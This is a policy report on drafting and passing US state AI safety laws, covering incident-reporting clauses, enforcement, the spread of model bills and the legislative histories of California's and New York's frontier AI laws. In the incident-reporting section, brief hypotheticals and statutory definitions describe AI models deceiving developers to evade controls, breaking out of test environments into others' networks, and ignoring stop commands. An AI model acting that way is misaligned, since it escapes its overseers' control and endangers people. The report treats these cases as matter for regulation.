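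ALEC's bill puts the duty on government. Any state or local restriction on lawful computing that the bill covers must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to laws that limit basic rights. The bill's open-ended list of four compelling interests includes action against fraud and risk management for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but not catastrophic risk from frontier models.

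Supporters see this as protection against hasty bans. It poses a problem for safety advocates because officials would have to demonstrate the need for a rule before the harm had happened. An ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from passing a contrary law, so the bill would mainly constrain agencies, cities and counties.

### Reporting

A reporting clause needs a triggering event, a deadline, a recipient and usually some promise of confidentiality. The three states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

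- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or steals or changes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

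A longer deadline gives developers time to establish the facts, while a shorter one lets officials warn others sooner. The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief, so a developer could claim the later of the two. Adding "whichever comes first" would prevent that. Illinois avoids the problem by starting the clock only at reasonable belief.

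A worked example shows how to test such a clause. Suppose a drafter begins with this:

> A frontier developer shall report a safety incident to the Office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. "Safety incident" means a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

Three invented incidents can be used to test the draft. The first is a breakout, in which an AI agent leaves its test environment, enters a medical supplier's network and copies files. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million. The second is a theft, in which an outsider copies a model's weights and no harm is known a month later. The third is a leak at a chemical plant, where a model that runs equipment ignores a stop command and two workers go to hospital. The developer's engineers suspect the model that day, but its lawyers do not finish their review until 40 days later.

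The draft misses the breakout and the theft because it requires an injury. It covers the plant leak, but the developer can wait until 43 days after the accident because the clock starts only when the developer makes its own determination. A company could postpone the report indefinitely by investigating slowly. A second draft changes both the event and the clock:

> (a) "Safety incident" means any of the following:
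> (1) a frontier model enters, without permission, a computer system that belongs to someone other than its developer or user;
> (2) a person obtains a frontier model's weights without permission; or
> (3) a frontier model disregards an instruction to stop, or evades a control, and this injures someone or creates a serious risk of injury.
>
> (b) A frontier developer shall report a safety incident to the Office within 72 hours after it learns, or with reasonable monitoring would have learned, facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that one has occurred.
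>
> (c) An internal investigation does not extend the deadline. The developer may correct or add to its report later.
>
> (d) An event that stays entirely within an isolated test is not a safety incident.

| Incident | First draft | The states' definition | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | No report | Report only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose materially | Report |
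| Theft | No report | No report unless death or injury follows | Report |
| Plant leak | Report up to 43 days later | Report within 15 days of discovery (California) or 72 hours of reasonable belief (Illinois) | Report within 3 days |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September 2026 that S.B. 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the legislator who carried the bill, called the lack of coverage a mistake.

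The second draft would send more reports to what may be a small office, and early reports will contain errors. Without the words "belongs to someone other than its developer or user", it would also require a report whenever a coding assistant opened the wrong folder. Developers would object that "reasonable monitoring" is vague. But if the clause counted only what a developer knew, a company that watched its models less would have fewer incidents to report. The penalty clause would also have to cover every frontier developer, or it would repeat the states' mistake.

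Confidentiality clauses often fail because of wrong cross-references. New York exempts developers' internal-use risk assessments from its public records law, but it cites section 1421, and the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", although its whistleblower protections are in section 20. Judges often correct obvious errors like these, but until one does, someone seeking the documents can argue for their release. A drafter should therefore recheck every reference after the last amendment.

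### Enforcement

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. This gives companies one enforcer with a consistent approach, but makes enforcement depend on that office's budget and priorities. The fines are also small, since a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to owe it. Drafters often forget to define what counts as one violation, so a company that files a report 30 days late may have committed one violation or 30. New York avoids this question for its disclosure statement by charging $1,000 a day.

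The liability bill relies on lawsuits by injured people, so what a company pays depends on the harm. It makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can collect the whole award from any one of them. If a court awards $10 million and finds the developer 70% responsible and the deployer 30%, the injured person could collect all $10 million from the deployer, which could then recover $7 million from the developer. Courts would set the shares by considering how much each company contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew, and how close its actions were to the injury.

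This protects injured people if one company is bankrupt or hard to sue, but a small deployer may have to pay first. The bill gives deployers some protection by voiding contracts that make them cover a frontier developer's liability. It makes each company jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A defendant could argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability. Replacing "to the extent that" with "if" would remove that argument.

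The bill does not require insurance or financial reserves. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth, and the threat of a judgment it could never pay in full adds little incentive to prevent the catastrophe.

### Rulemaking power

A drafter can settle the details in the bill, delegate them to an agency or leave them to courts. New York delegates broadly. California lets its Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents, so its officials have to settle most other questions through forms, guidance and enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the choices California makes at this stage will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The Illinois act has no general rulemaking clause, and the liability bill leaves the details to judges.

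Drafters often confuse "may" and "shall". Illinois requires its emergency management agency to designate at least one federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's own rules, including the audits. If no federal text qualifies, the agency cannot comply. California and New York used "may" in the same place. When a rule is essential, though, the drafter should write "shall" instead of "may" and give a date.

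### Relation to other laws

This clause determines whether the bill adds to existing law or replaces it. All three states leave duties under other laws in place, and they let a developer meet some or all of the state's requirements by following an approved federal standard. The liability bill goes further by keeping every existing ground for a lawsuit and providing that compliance with a regulation does not by itself defeat a claim. Developers usually want a "safe harbour" instead, which would protect companies that follow approved standards. That would encourage companies to adopt the standards, but it would also excuse them if the standards turned out to be too weak.

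States can also override their own cities. California overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois makes regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, without mentioning risk. A company could argue that this prevents Chicago from regulating deceptive customer chatbots that run on frontier models. A drafter should name both the technology and the subject, such as catastrophic risk, that the state is taking over.

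Some of these clauses have no effect. ALEC's bill provides that it does not preempt federal law, which no state law can do anyway.

### Severability

Legislatures use a severability clause to ask courts to keep the rest of a law when striking down part of it. The California, New York and ALEC texts and the liability bill all include one. The Illinois act does not, but a general Illinois statute applies the same rule. Some states may not have such a statute, so a model bill should include the clause.

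Drafters often add a standard severability clause without checking whether the remaining parts could work alone. If a court struck down the section of the liability bill that makes AI models products, most of the bill would have nothing to apply to. A fallback can help, such as a provision that the law applies to models above the computing threshold if the capability definition is invalid.

### Effective date

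A law that takes effect quickly brings protection sooner but gives companies and agencies less time to prepare. ALEC's bill would take effect as soon as the governor approved it, and the liability bill after 90 days. If a bill gives no date, the state's default applies. The Illinois act has no general effective date, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

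A bill can start different duties at different times. Illinois delayed its audits until 2028, and a July 2025 version of S.B. 53 would have delayed its own audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Staggered dates have to be consistent, though. From 2027 Illinois requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their safety frameworks, but it does not require the frameworks until 2028. The gap should matter little because California already requires frameworks.

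A drafter must also decide whether the law applies to existing products. The liability bill would cover any harm after its effective date, even from a model released years earlier. Without that rule, models already on the market would stay outside the law for as long as people used them. But under this rule, a court could also draw an adverse inference against a developer that discarded its test records before the law existed. Limiting the record-keeping duty to documents that the developer still had on the effective date would be fairer and would weaken the bill very little.

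## Finding legislators to carry a model bill and spreading it between states

A group that wants the same law in several states has to find a legislator in each one to introduce the bill, then track how each legislature changes the wording.

### Why legislators take outside text

Most state legislators have short sessions and little help. Montana's legislature meets for up to 90 days every two years. In 2012 an Oregon representative's staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week between sessions. A Virginia legislator complained in 1981 that nobody could read more than 1,600 documents in five weeks. Both men were explaining why they valued ALEC, the association of conservative legislators and companies. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014), a study of which legislators use ALEC's texts, includes both accounts.

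AI is a technical subject, and legislators face a fast-growing number of bills on it. ALEC counted about 130 state AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and well over 1,000 in 2025. An outside group can give a busy legislator a finished text, a summary, an expert witness and replies to the likely objections, which may save weeks of work. On this view, lobbyists make it easier for legislators to do what they already wanted to do, and seldom change their minds.

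ALEC is a useful test because it supplies text and research but does not itself give money to candidates. Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC list of the laws that states had enacted from its model bills in 1995, which has 231 laws across 49 states (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year). He compared it with a survey in which legislators described how they spent their time and which groups supported them most. His regression predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituent work, and about two where they spent the most. The median state passed three. The regression also predicts eight laws for the most conservative state government and three for the most liberal.

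He then examined 1,236 legislators in ten states, of whom 53% had put their names to at least one ALEC bill. Committee leaders usually have more staff, so he used leadership posts as a rough measure of how much help a legislator had. Members without such a post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, and members with three or more took 7%. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35% against 10%, and disappeared among the most liberal.

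These are correlations from a single year three decades ago. ALEC compiled the list itself, though for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of its entries to real laws in the ten states he checked. No group on the left worked on a similar scale, so the study couldn't test whether overworked liberals would have relied on a liberal equivalent. Virginia delegate Patrick Hope's account hints that they might have. He said some fellow progressives had introduced ALEC bills because someone presented them as good for business and nobody on staff had time to find out what the other side thought.

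### Choosing the legislator

The legislators who most want a bill drafted by an outside group are often junior members who struggle to pass it, because committee chairs usually decide which bills get a hearing. Many groups therefore look for a chair or party leader to carry the bill, or pair one with a keen junior member. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced California's 2024 bill on automated decisions, chaired the Assembly committee that handles technology and privacy. Robert Rodriguez, who carried Colorado's AI law that year, was the Senate majority leader.

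Sponsoring a model bill can also mean giving up another bill, because some legislatures limit how many each member can introduce. Colorado normally allows five a session. Text that is easy to adapt also helps a bill spread between states. ALEC's Right to Compute Act has brackets for the relevant articles of each state's constitution and the right place in its code.

Legislators like to make a bill their own. Tommy Thompson, later governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings, disguising them a little and declaring them his. A group that insists on public credit may lose its sponsor, but it may be accused of hiding its role if it gives up all credit. The group should decide before the first hearing which changes to the bill would end its support, because there is rarely time to consult a board in the last week of a session.

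### The Workday bills

Workday sells human resources software, including tools that screen job applicants. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* describes a model bill, marked confidential, that had circulated among state lawmakers and their aides. Central parts of it closely match AI bills that legislators introduced in New York and Washington on 8 January 2024, Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, Illinois on 8 February and California on 15 February.

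The text seems to have spread in several ways. Connecticut senator James Maroney said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft. Washington representative Clyde Shavers worked with Workday and other technology companies, and also spoke to Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator whose bill Workday had helped to shape. She was open about Workday's role, and the press release announcing her bill quoted Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse, who was pleased that the company had contributed. Workday said that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, the wording probably reached those states through another legislator or another state's bill.

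Maroney also ran a working group of legislators from many states, which he had used to spread a data privacy law that Connecticut passed and other states copied. A Workday executive presented the company's approach to the group on 1 March 2024, but all six bills were already public, so that meeting can't explain the matches. In a statement published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 62 legislators from 32 states said that in 2025 they would release draft models, take comments on them and share resources, and that no member would be taken to endorse another's text. The signatories included Bauer-Kahan, Shavers and Rodriguez, as well as Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Zolnikov, who wrote Montana's right-to-compute law. They were unlikely to agree on one model because their aims were so different.

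Besides the narrow "controlling factor" definition, civil liberties and labour groups objected to the Workday text because it let companies assess their own tools with no independent check. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said this left companies with a conflict of interest. The groups also objected that workers who thought a tool had discriminated against them could not sue under the bills.

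Workday replied that a tool that makes a decision differs from one that informs a person who stays accountable for it. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. According to *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024), the company endorsed California's proposal after legislators removed a provision that let citizens sue. Workday argued that private suits would leave technical questions to non-expert judges and produce inconsistent results. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College professor who studies AI bias, answered that Americans generally assert their rights by suing.

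Shavers defended working with companies as a way to avoid conflicting state rules. Maroney denied peddling industry-written bills, and pointed out that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, was running advertisements against the legislation. Colorado's AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed that state's related bill because it relied on companies to report on themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed Bauer-Kahan's bill because the assessments might be disclosed in litigation.

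None of the six bills became law in 2024. California's passed the Assembly, and senators narrowed it to employment, but the Senate never held a final vote on it. Connecticut's passed the Senate but stalled in the House after the governor signalled a veto. That August, Illinois passed a different law that put AI in hiring under its Human Rights Act. This let workers go to court, which the Workday text would not have allowed.

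Legislators introduced wording from Workday's draft more readily than they passed it. Colorado came closest to success. Rodriguez's 2024 law shared much of the Connecticut bill's structure, including impact assessments and enforcement by the attorney general alone, but it used the broader "substantial factor" test. Legislators then postponed its start to June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a comparable bill by delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado in 2025. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Maldonado and Maroney then planned several separate bills for 2026, and Maroney put more weight on transparency. Connecticut did enact a broad AI law in 2026.

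### ALEC's members and the right to compute

The legislators who might carry ALEC's bills are already members, an advantage Workday lacked. A notice on ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord* describes the procedure. A member legislator submits a draft, ALEC posts it online before a meeting, and a task force debates it and votes. Legislators on the board give final approval. ALEC removes failed drafts from its website, which makes it harder to see what its members rejected.

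Companies also sit on the task forces. When Hertel-Fernandez wrote, legislators paid $50 a year to belong to ALEC, and companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. He cites New York Times reporting that corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC responded that legislators always had the final say. Both can be true, because corporate members can block a draft before it reaches the board.

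ALEC reported that more than 400 state lawmakers attended its 2026 annual meeting, which approved 74 model policies. One would set transparency and liability rules for AI in mental health and offer developers a voluntary safe harbour. Between meetings, members can call a help desk and use the 2026 toolkit, which has a short fact sheet with a state example for each AI policy. Allied groups also circulate the model policies. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, recommends the Right to Compute Act to states and refers readers to both Montana's law and ALEC's version.

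Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* described the Montana law as nearly identical to ALEC's later model, but Montana's law requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls, and ALEC's model does not. The model mentions such a policy only as an example of what a government may have a compelling reason to require. A legislator who introduces the model unchanged therefore proposes Montana's limits on government without its one clear safety duty. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* includes the duty.

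| State | Progress of right-to-compute bills |
|---|---|
| Montana | Law since 2025 |
| New Hampshire | House passed it unanimously; did not become law, and went to interim study in 2026 |
| Ohio | A House committee approved an amended text on 10 June 2026 |
| South Carolina | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| Idaho | Failed in committee |

A right-to-compute bill can fail or stall despite strong early support. In New Hampshire, the House committee voted 15–0 for HB 1124, and ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying arm, told senators that the state could become the second in the country with such a law. By June, Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) listed the bill as dead. In Ohio, nearly all the witnesses at four hearings supported that state's bill, according to the Mackinac Center's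 *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), a supporter's account. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), showed no floor vote after the June committee report.

ALEC has had a higher success rate over the longer run. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin estimated that legislators introduced 10,370 bills derived from ALEC proposals between 1995 and 2013 and enacted 1,573 of them, about 15%. At that rate, a group that wants three laws should expect to need about 20 legislators to introduce its bill, and it may need more for a new and contested subject such as frontier AI.

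### Publishing a bill, or copying a statute

Groups that have no legislators as members can publish a model bill and ask local allies to take it to their own legislators. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would treat chatbots as products and make their makers responsible for the harm they cause. Its opening pages list the groups behind it, including Texas Appleseed, Oregon Consumer Justice and a South Carolina small business chamber, so a legislator in Texas or Oregon can see which local organisation might testify. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* lists more than 70 endorsers from consumer, labour, child safety and other fields. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, also offers states model bills.

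These groups were competing with another text. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six were structured like Oregon's law but had changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots within another service, which could have exempted Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, and several applied their rules for children only if the company had firm knowledge of a user's age.

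Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes at a Hawaii hearing. Google did not answer questions about whether it had helped write them. An executive at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, had not seen any model bill and said that Google was just consistent about what it wanted. The group itself objected to the age provisions, which it thought could force companies in Hawaii to verify users' ages or collect excessive data on them. The evidence of coordination is weaker here than in the Workday case, since nobody has produced a draft. Shared wording might come from one lobbyist, or from legislators who all started with Oregon's law and heard the same requests.

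*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had chatbot laws by June 2026. They included Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska, but not Hawaii or Arizona. Nebraska's bill had looked likely to die in committee in March.

A statute can serve as a model without anyone promoting it as one. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduced the frontier AI text of California and New York. Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also had bills on catastrophic risk, most with their own additions. An enacted text reassures legislators because another state's lawyers have already reviewed it and companies are already complying with it. Legislators who copy the text also copy its errors, as Illinois did with a term that New York had left undefined.

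### Drafts that found nobody to carry them

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a complete federal bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up an agency to license the riskiest AI systems and given it emergency powers to halt them. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, returned to the problem in a series of online posts in 2025, arguing that AI governance had far too many people producing policy ideas and too few turning them into bills and lobbying for them. He estimated that there were about three researchers for every advocate, and called the results "orphaned policies." His group was short of money and asking for donations, so he had an interest in this conclusion. His diagnosis is still plausible, but his own bill doesn't support it well, because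 it had full text and paid advocates and still had no legislator to carry it.

The size of the request probably mattered more. Sponsoring the bill meant defending a new agency, a licensing system and emergency powers all at once, in a Congress that had passed no broad AI law. California's S.B. 53, by contrast, required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A group with a large proposal can offer one part as a separate short bill and keep the rest for later, though if the easiest part passes, the group may lose the argument for the others.

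Chinese scholars publish model laws without expecting anyone to introduce them as written. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft in 2023 and revised it in 2024. The draft would require permits for AI activities on a "negative list" of risky uses and only registration for the rest. A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, released a draft in March 2024 that would place "critical" AI under special supervision.

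Ministries, the State Council (the cabinet) and committees of the legislature draft most Chinese laws, though groups of deputies may also propose bills. The scholars were therefore writing for officials, who for a time seemed to want a draft, since the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law. The 2025 plan replaced it with a general promise to work on AI legislation. Neither draft has become law, but both give foreign readers an unusually clear view of what Chinese specialists consider reasonable, which a ministry's internal draft would not.

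### Capture and hidden authorship

One argument for outside drafting is that a company that builds hiring software knows how employers use it, while few legislators do. Jarrell Cook, a Workday lobbyist, told Washington lawmakers that most of them had not run for office thinking about AI as often as his company did. Common wording also helps firms that operate in 50 states, especially small ones, which have fewer lawyers. Legislators still keep control of the bills, as they did when they changed California's and declined to pass the rest. Their working group also heard from people outside industry.

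Critics can still object to model bills. Workday's draft gave workers no right to sue, while the company was defending a class action by Derek Mobley, a job applicant who alleged that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday called the suit meritless. If a model bill has a flaw, every state that adopts its wording also adopts the flaw. Legislators also get more drafting help from some groups than from others. ALICE, a progressive library of model bills founded in 2012, had no member legislators and far less money than ALEC, so a legislator short of time was more likely to come across ALEC's bills than ALICE's.

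*Corporate influence, conservative "model bills," and state economic outcomes* (Biolsi and Leguizamón, 2025) found that enacting many ALEC bills had no effect on a state's output, given how much economic freedom the state already had. That result is disappointing for ALEC, which promises growth, but it doesn't answer ALEC's critics, because total output can stay the same while companies gain and workers lose.

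Secrecy is much harder to defend than outside drafting. Workday's expertise justifies asking for its advice but not keeping that advice confidential. Uniform rules don't require secrecy either, since the Uniform Law Commission drafts in public. The best argument for secrecy is that people may judge a bill by its author if they know who wrote it. Maroney had to defend bills described as "industry-written" while part of the industry was paying to defeat them, and a safety group's name can similarly hurt a bill among legislators who distrust the group. But Bauer-Kahan named Workday in her announcement, and her bill went further than most of the others.

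Disclosure rules mostly cover lobbying, not authorship. A federal lobbying report shows who paid, roughly how much, and which bills the lobbyist worked on, but not who wrote each clause. California's practice of naming outside sponsors is the main exception, and Congress's "by request" label is optional.

Voluntary disclosure is inconsistent. EPIC's coalition lists its endorsers in the bill itself. ALEC publishes its finished model bills but does not always show who drafted them. When Hertel-Fernandez wrote, it did not publish the names of its corporate members. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an outside advocacy group, announced in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it had written the AI tax bill that ALEC's members adopted in July 2025. ALEC's toolkit credits ALEC's own task force for all seven policies in the toolkit, and ALEC's fact sheet on the tax bill does not mention the alliance.

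A legislature could close most of this gap by requiring a member who introduces a bill to name any outside group that supplied a substantial part of the text. Members could evade the rule by rewording the text, and staff would have to decide what counts as substantial. Even without such a rule, a group that wants to be trusted can post its draft online with a date, its authors and its funders before the first legislator introduces it.

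## What happens to AI safety bills between draft and law

After a bill is introduced, committees, opponents, companies and finally the governor can all get provisions removed or added. Four state bills on frontier AI have been through the whole process. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Governors signed the other three: California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislatures passed in 2025, and Illinois's S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which passed in 2026.

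### How California's records name sponsors

Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff publish an analysis that summarises the text, usually gives arguments from both sides and names any outside sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) identified three of S.B. 53's supporters as sponsors: Encode, which began as a youth campaign on AI; Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety laws; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025), whose staff write the analyses for floor votes, named the same three on the "SOURCE" line near the top of its analysis. That line normally reads "Author" when a bill has no outside sponsor.

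These entries show which groups were behind a bill but not who wrote a particular clause, and staff sometimes carry old material forward. The Rules Committee's staff checked their list of S.B. 53's supporters on 9 September 2025. They also printed a statement from the author's office that incident reports would go to the attorney general, although amendments four days earlier had redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Their list left out Anthropic, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed as a supporter two days later. The Assembly's list includes Encode under three names. Anyone using these documents should check which version of the bill each part describes.

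### S.B. 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener carried S.B. 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the bill's co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode). The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents.

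The bill went further than any of the state laws that followed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked whether they complied. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the law's scope and set auditing standards. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

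KQED reported the arguments for and against the bill shortly before the final votes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Four supporters called the bill "remarkably light-touch" given the scale of the danger. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that people could support it without finding extinction scenarios plausible.

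In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to the bill, several in response to a letter from Anthropic. The amendments dropped a proposed state division for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

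In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He nonetheless wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

### S.B. 53 and the governor's expert report

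Newsom then convened a group of experts to help California "develop workable guardrails", a phrase quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group.

While the experts worked, Wiener started again with a much smaller bill, S.B. 53. In April 2025, it covered only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no letters against it, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. The experts published their final report in June and recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessment of risks. On 8 July, after the Senate had voted, Wiener added the bill's main safety duties, which were safety protocols, transparency reports and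 incident reporting.

The sponsors acknowledged that the report did not endorse any bill, but it let them present new duties as advice from the governor's own experts. A trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also used the report, quoting its warning that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of risky models, such as China's DeepSeek. The coalition lost that argument, and the final law relies more on company size than S.B. 1047 did, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Newsom signed it although he had criticised S.B. 1047 for focusing on the largest models, which suggests he cared more about how demanding the duties were.

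On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, state whether they could shut it down, report imminent threats within 24 hours and, from 2030, submit to annual outside audits. The committee also set fines of up to $10 million, where the printed bill had left the amounts blank. But it narrowed the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure the staff noted Anthropic had recently used in its own proposed transparency framework.

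The bill kept the published thresholds and the 24-hour deadline but lost the audit and the shutdown statement. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including raising the revenue cutoff to $500 million and preempting local rules on frontier models. The staff did not identify which opponents had requested which changes, but several match requests in the Chamber of Commerce coalition's July letter.

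| Provision | July text | September text | What the coalition wanted in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | No "unfettered" power for the attorney general |
| Misleading statements about risk | Banned | Banned, except reasonable statements made in good faith | A test of intent |
| Safety plan | Described "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Less detail, so as not to help attackers |
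| Catastrophic risk | Could arise from one incident, a scheme or a course of conduct | One incident only, and not from publicly available information | A narrower definition, with public information excluded |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Contractors covered, but not defined as employees |

These matches are good evidence of influence but not proof, since legislators may have had other reasons and private conversations leave no record. The bill's treatment of contractors changed more than the coalition had asked, and the committee's staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors had lost whistleblower protection as a result.

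The coalition also wanted the law to cover models according to risk, give companies more time to investigate incidents and let them correct violations before paying a fine, but it did not get these changes. Its members still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in S.B. 1047.

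### What the smaller fine meant

The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but only one kind of violation could have drawn the larger fine.

| Violation | July cap | September cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing with no serious risk, or unknowing with serious risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
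| Knowing, with serious risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

"Serious risk" means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The September text required courts to base the fine on the violation's severity, so a late document would rarely bring a $1 million fine. But the maximum fine for such a mistake still rose a hundredfold, and companies lost a 30-day period to fix a first minor violation. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now bring a $1 million fine. The change weakened the law most against companies that repeatedly and knowingly took serious risks, where a large fine would matter most.

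The narrower definition of an incident has caused a more visible problem. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, the bill required them to report either one only if someone died or was injured. A year later, the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, a gap that Wiener called a mistake. The July wording might have covered it if officials had treated the intrusion as damage to property.

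### The RAISE Act

New York's printed bills name the legislators who introduced them but have no line for outside sponsors, so it is harder to trace who shaped the RAISE Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores carried it. Bores's memo for the bill set out four duties for AI companies: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, refrain from firing employees who raise concerns, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares these duties with the final law, which kept the safety plan and the incident reports.

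The March 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained all four and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the legislature passed in June had neither the audit provision nor the whistleblower section. Bores explained that state labor law already protected most or all of the conduct the whistleblower section covered. MultiState gives no comparable explanation for the audit.

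The June text also replaced caps on fines tied to spending with fixed amounts. In March, the cap was 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, set the caps at $10 million and $30 million. The cap for a first violation therefore fell from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion, but rose from $5 million to $10 million for one that had spent $100 million.

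Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and she used a chapter amendment, in which a New York governor signs the bill the legislature passed in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill with agreed changes. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she first proposed replacing the RAISE Act with an almost exact copy of S.B. 53. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened a veto otherwise.

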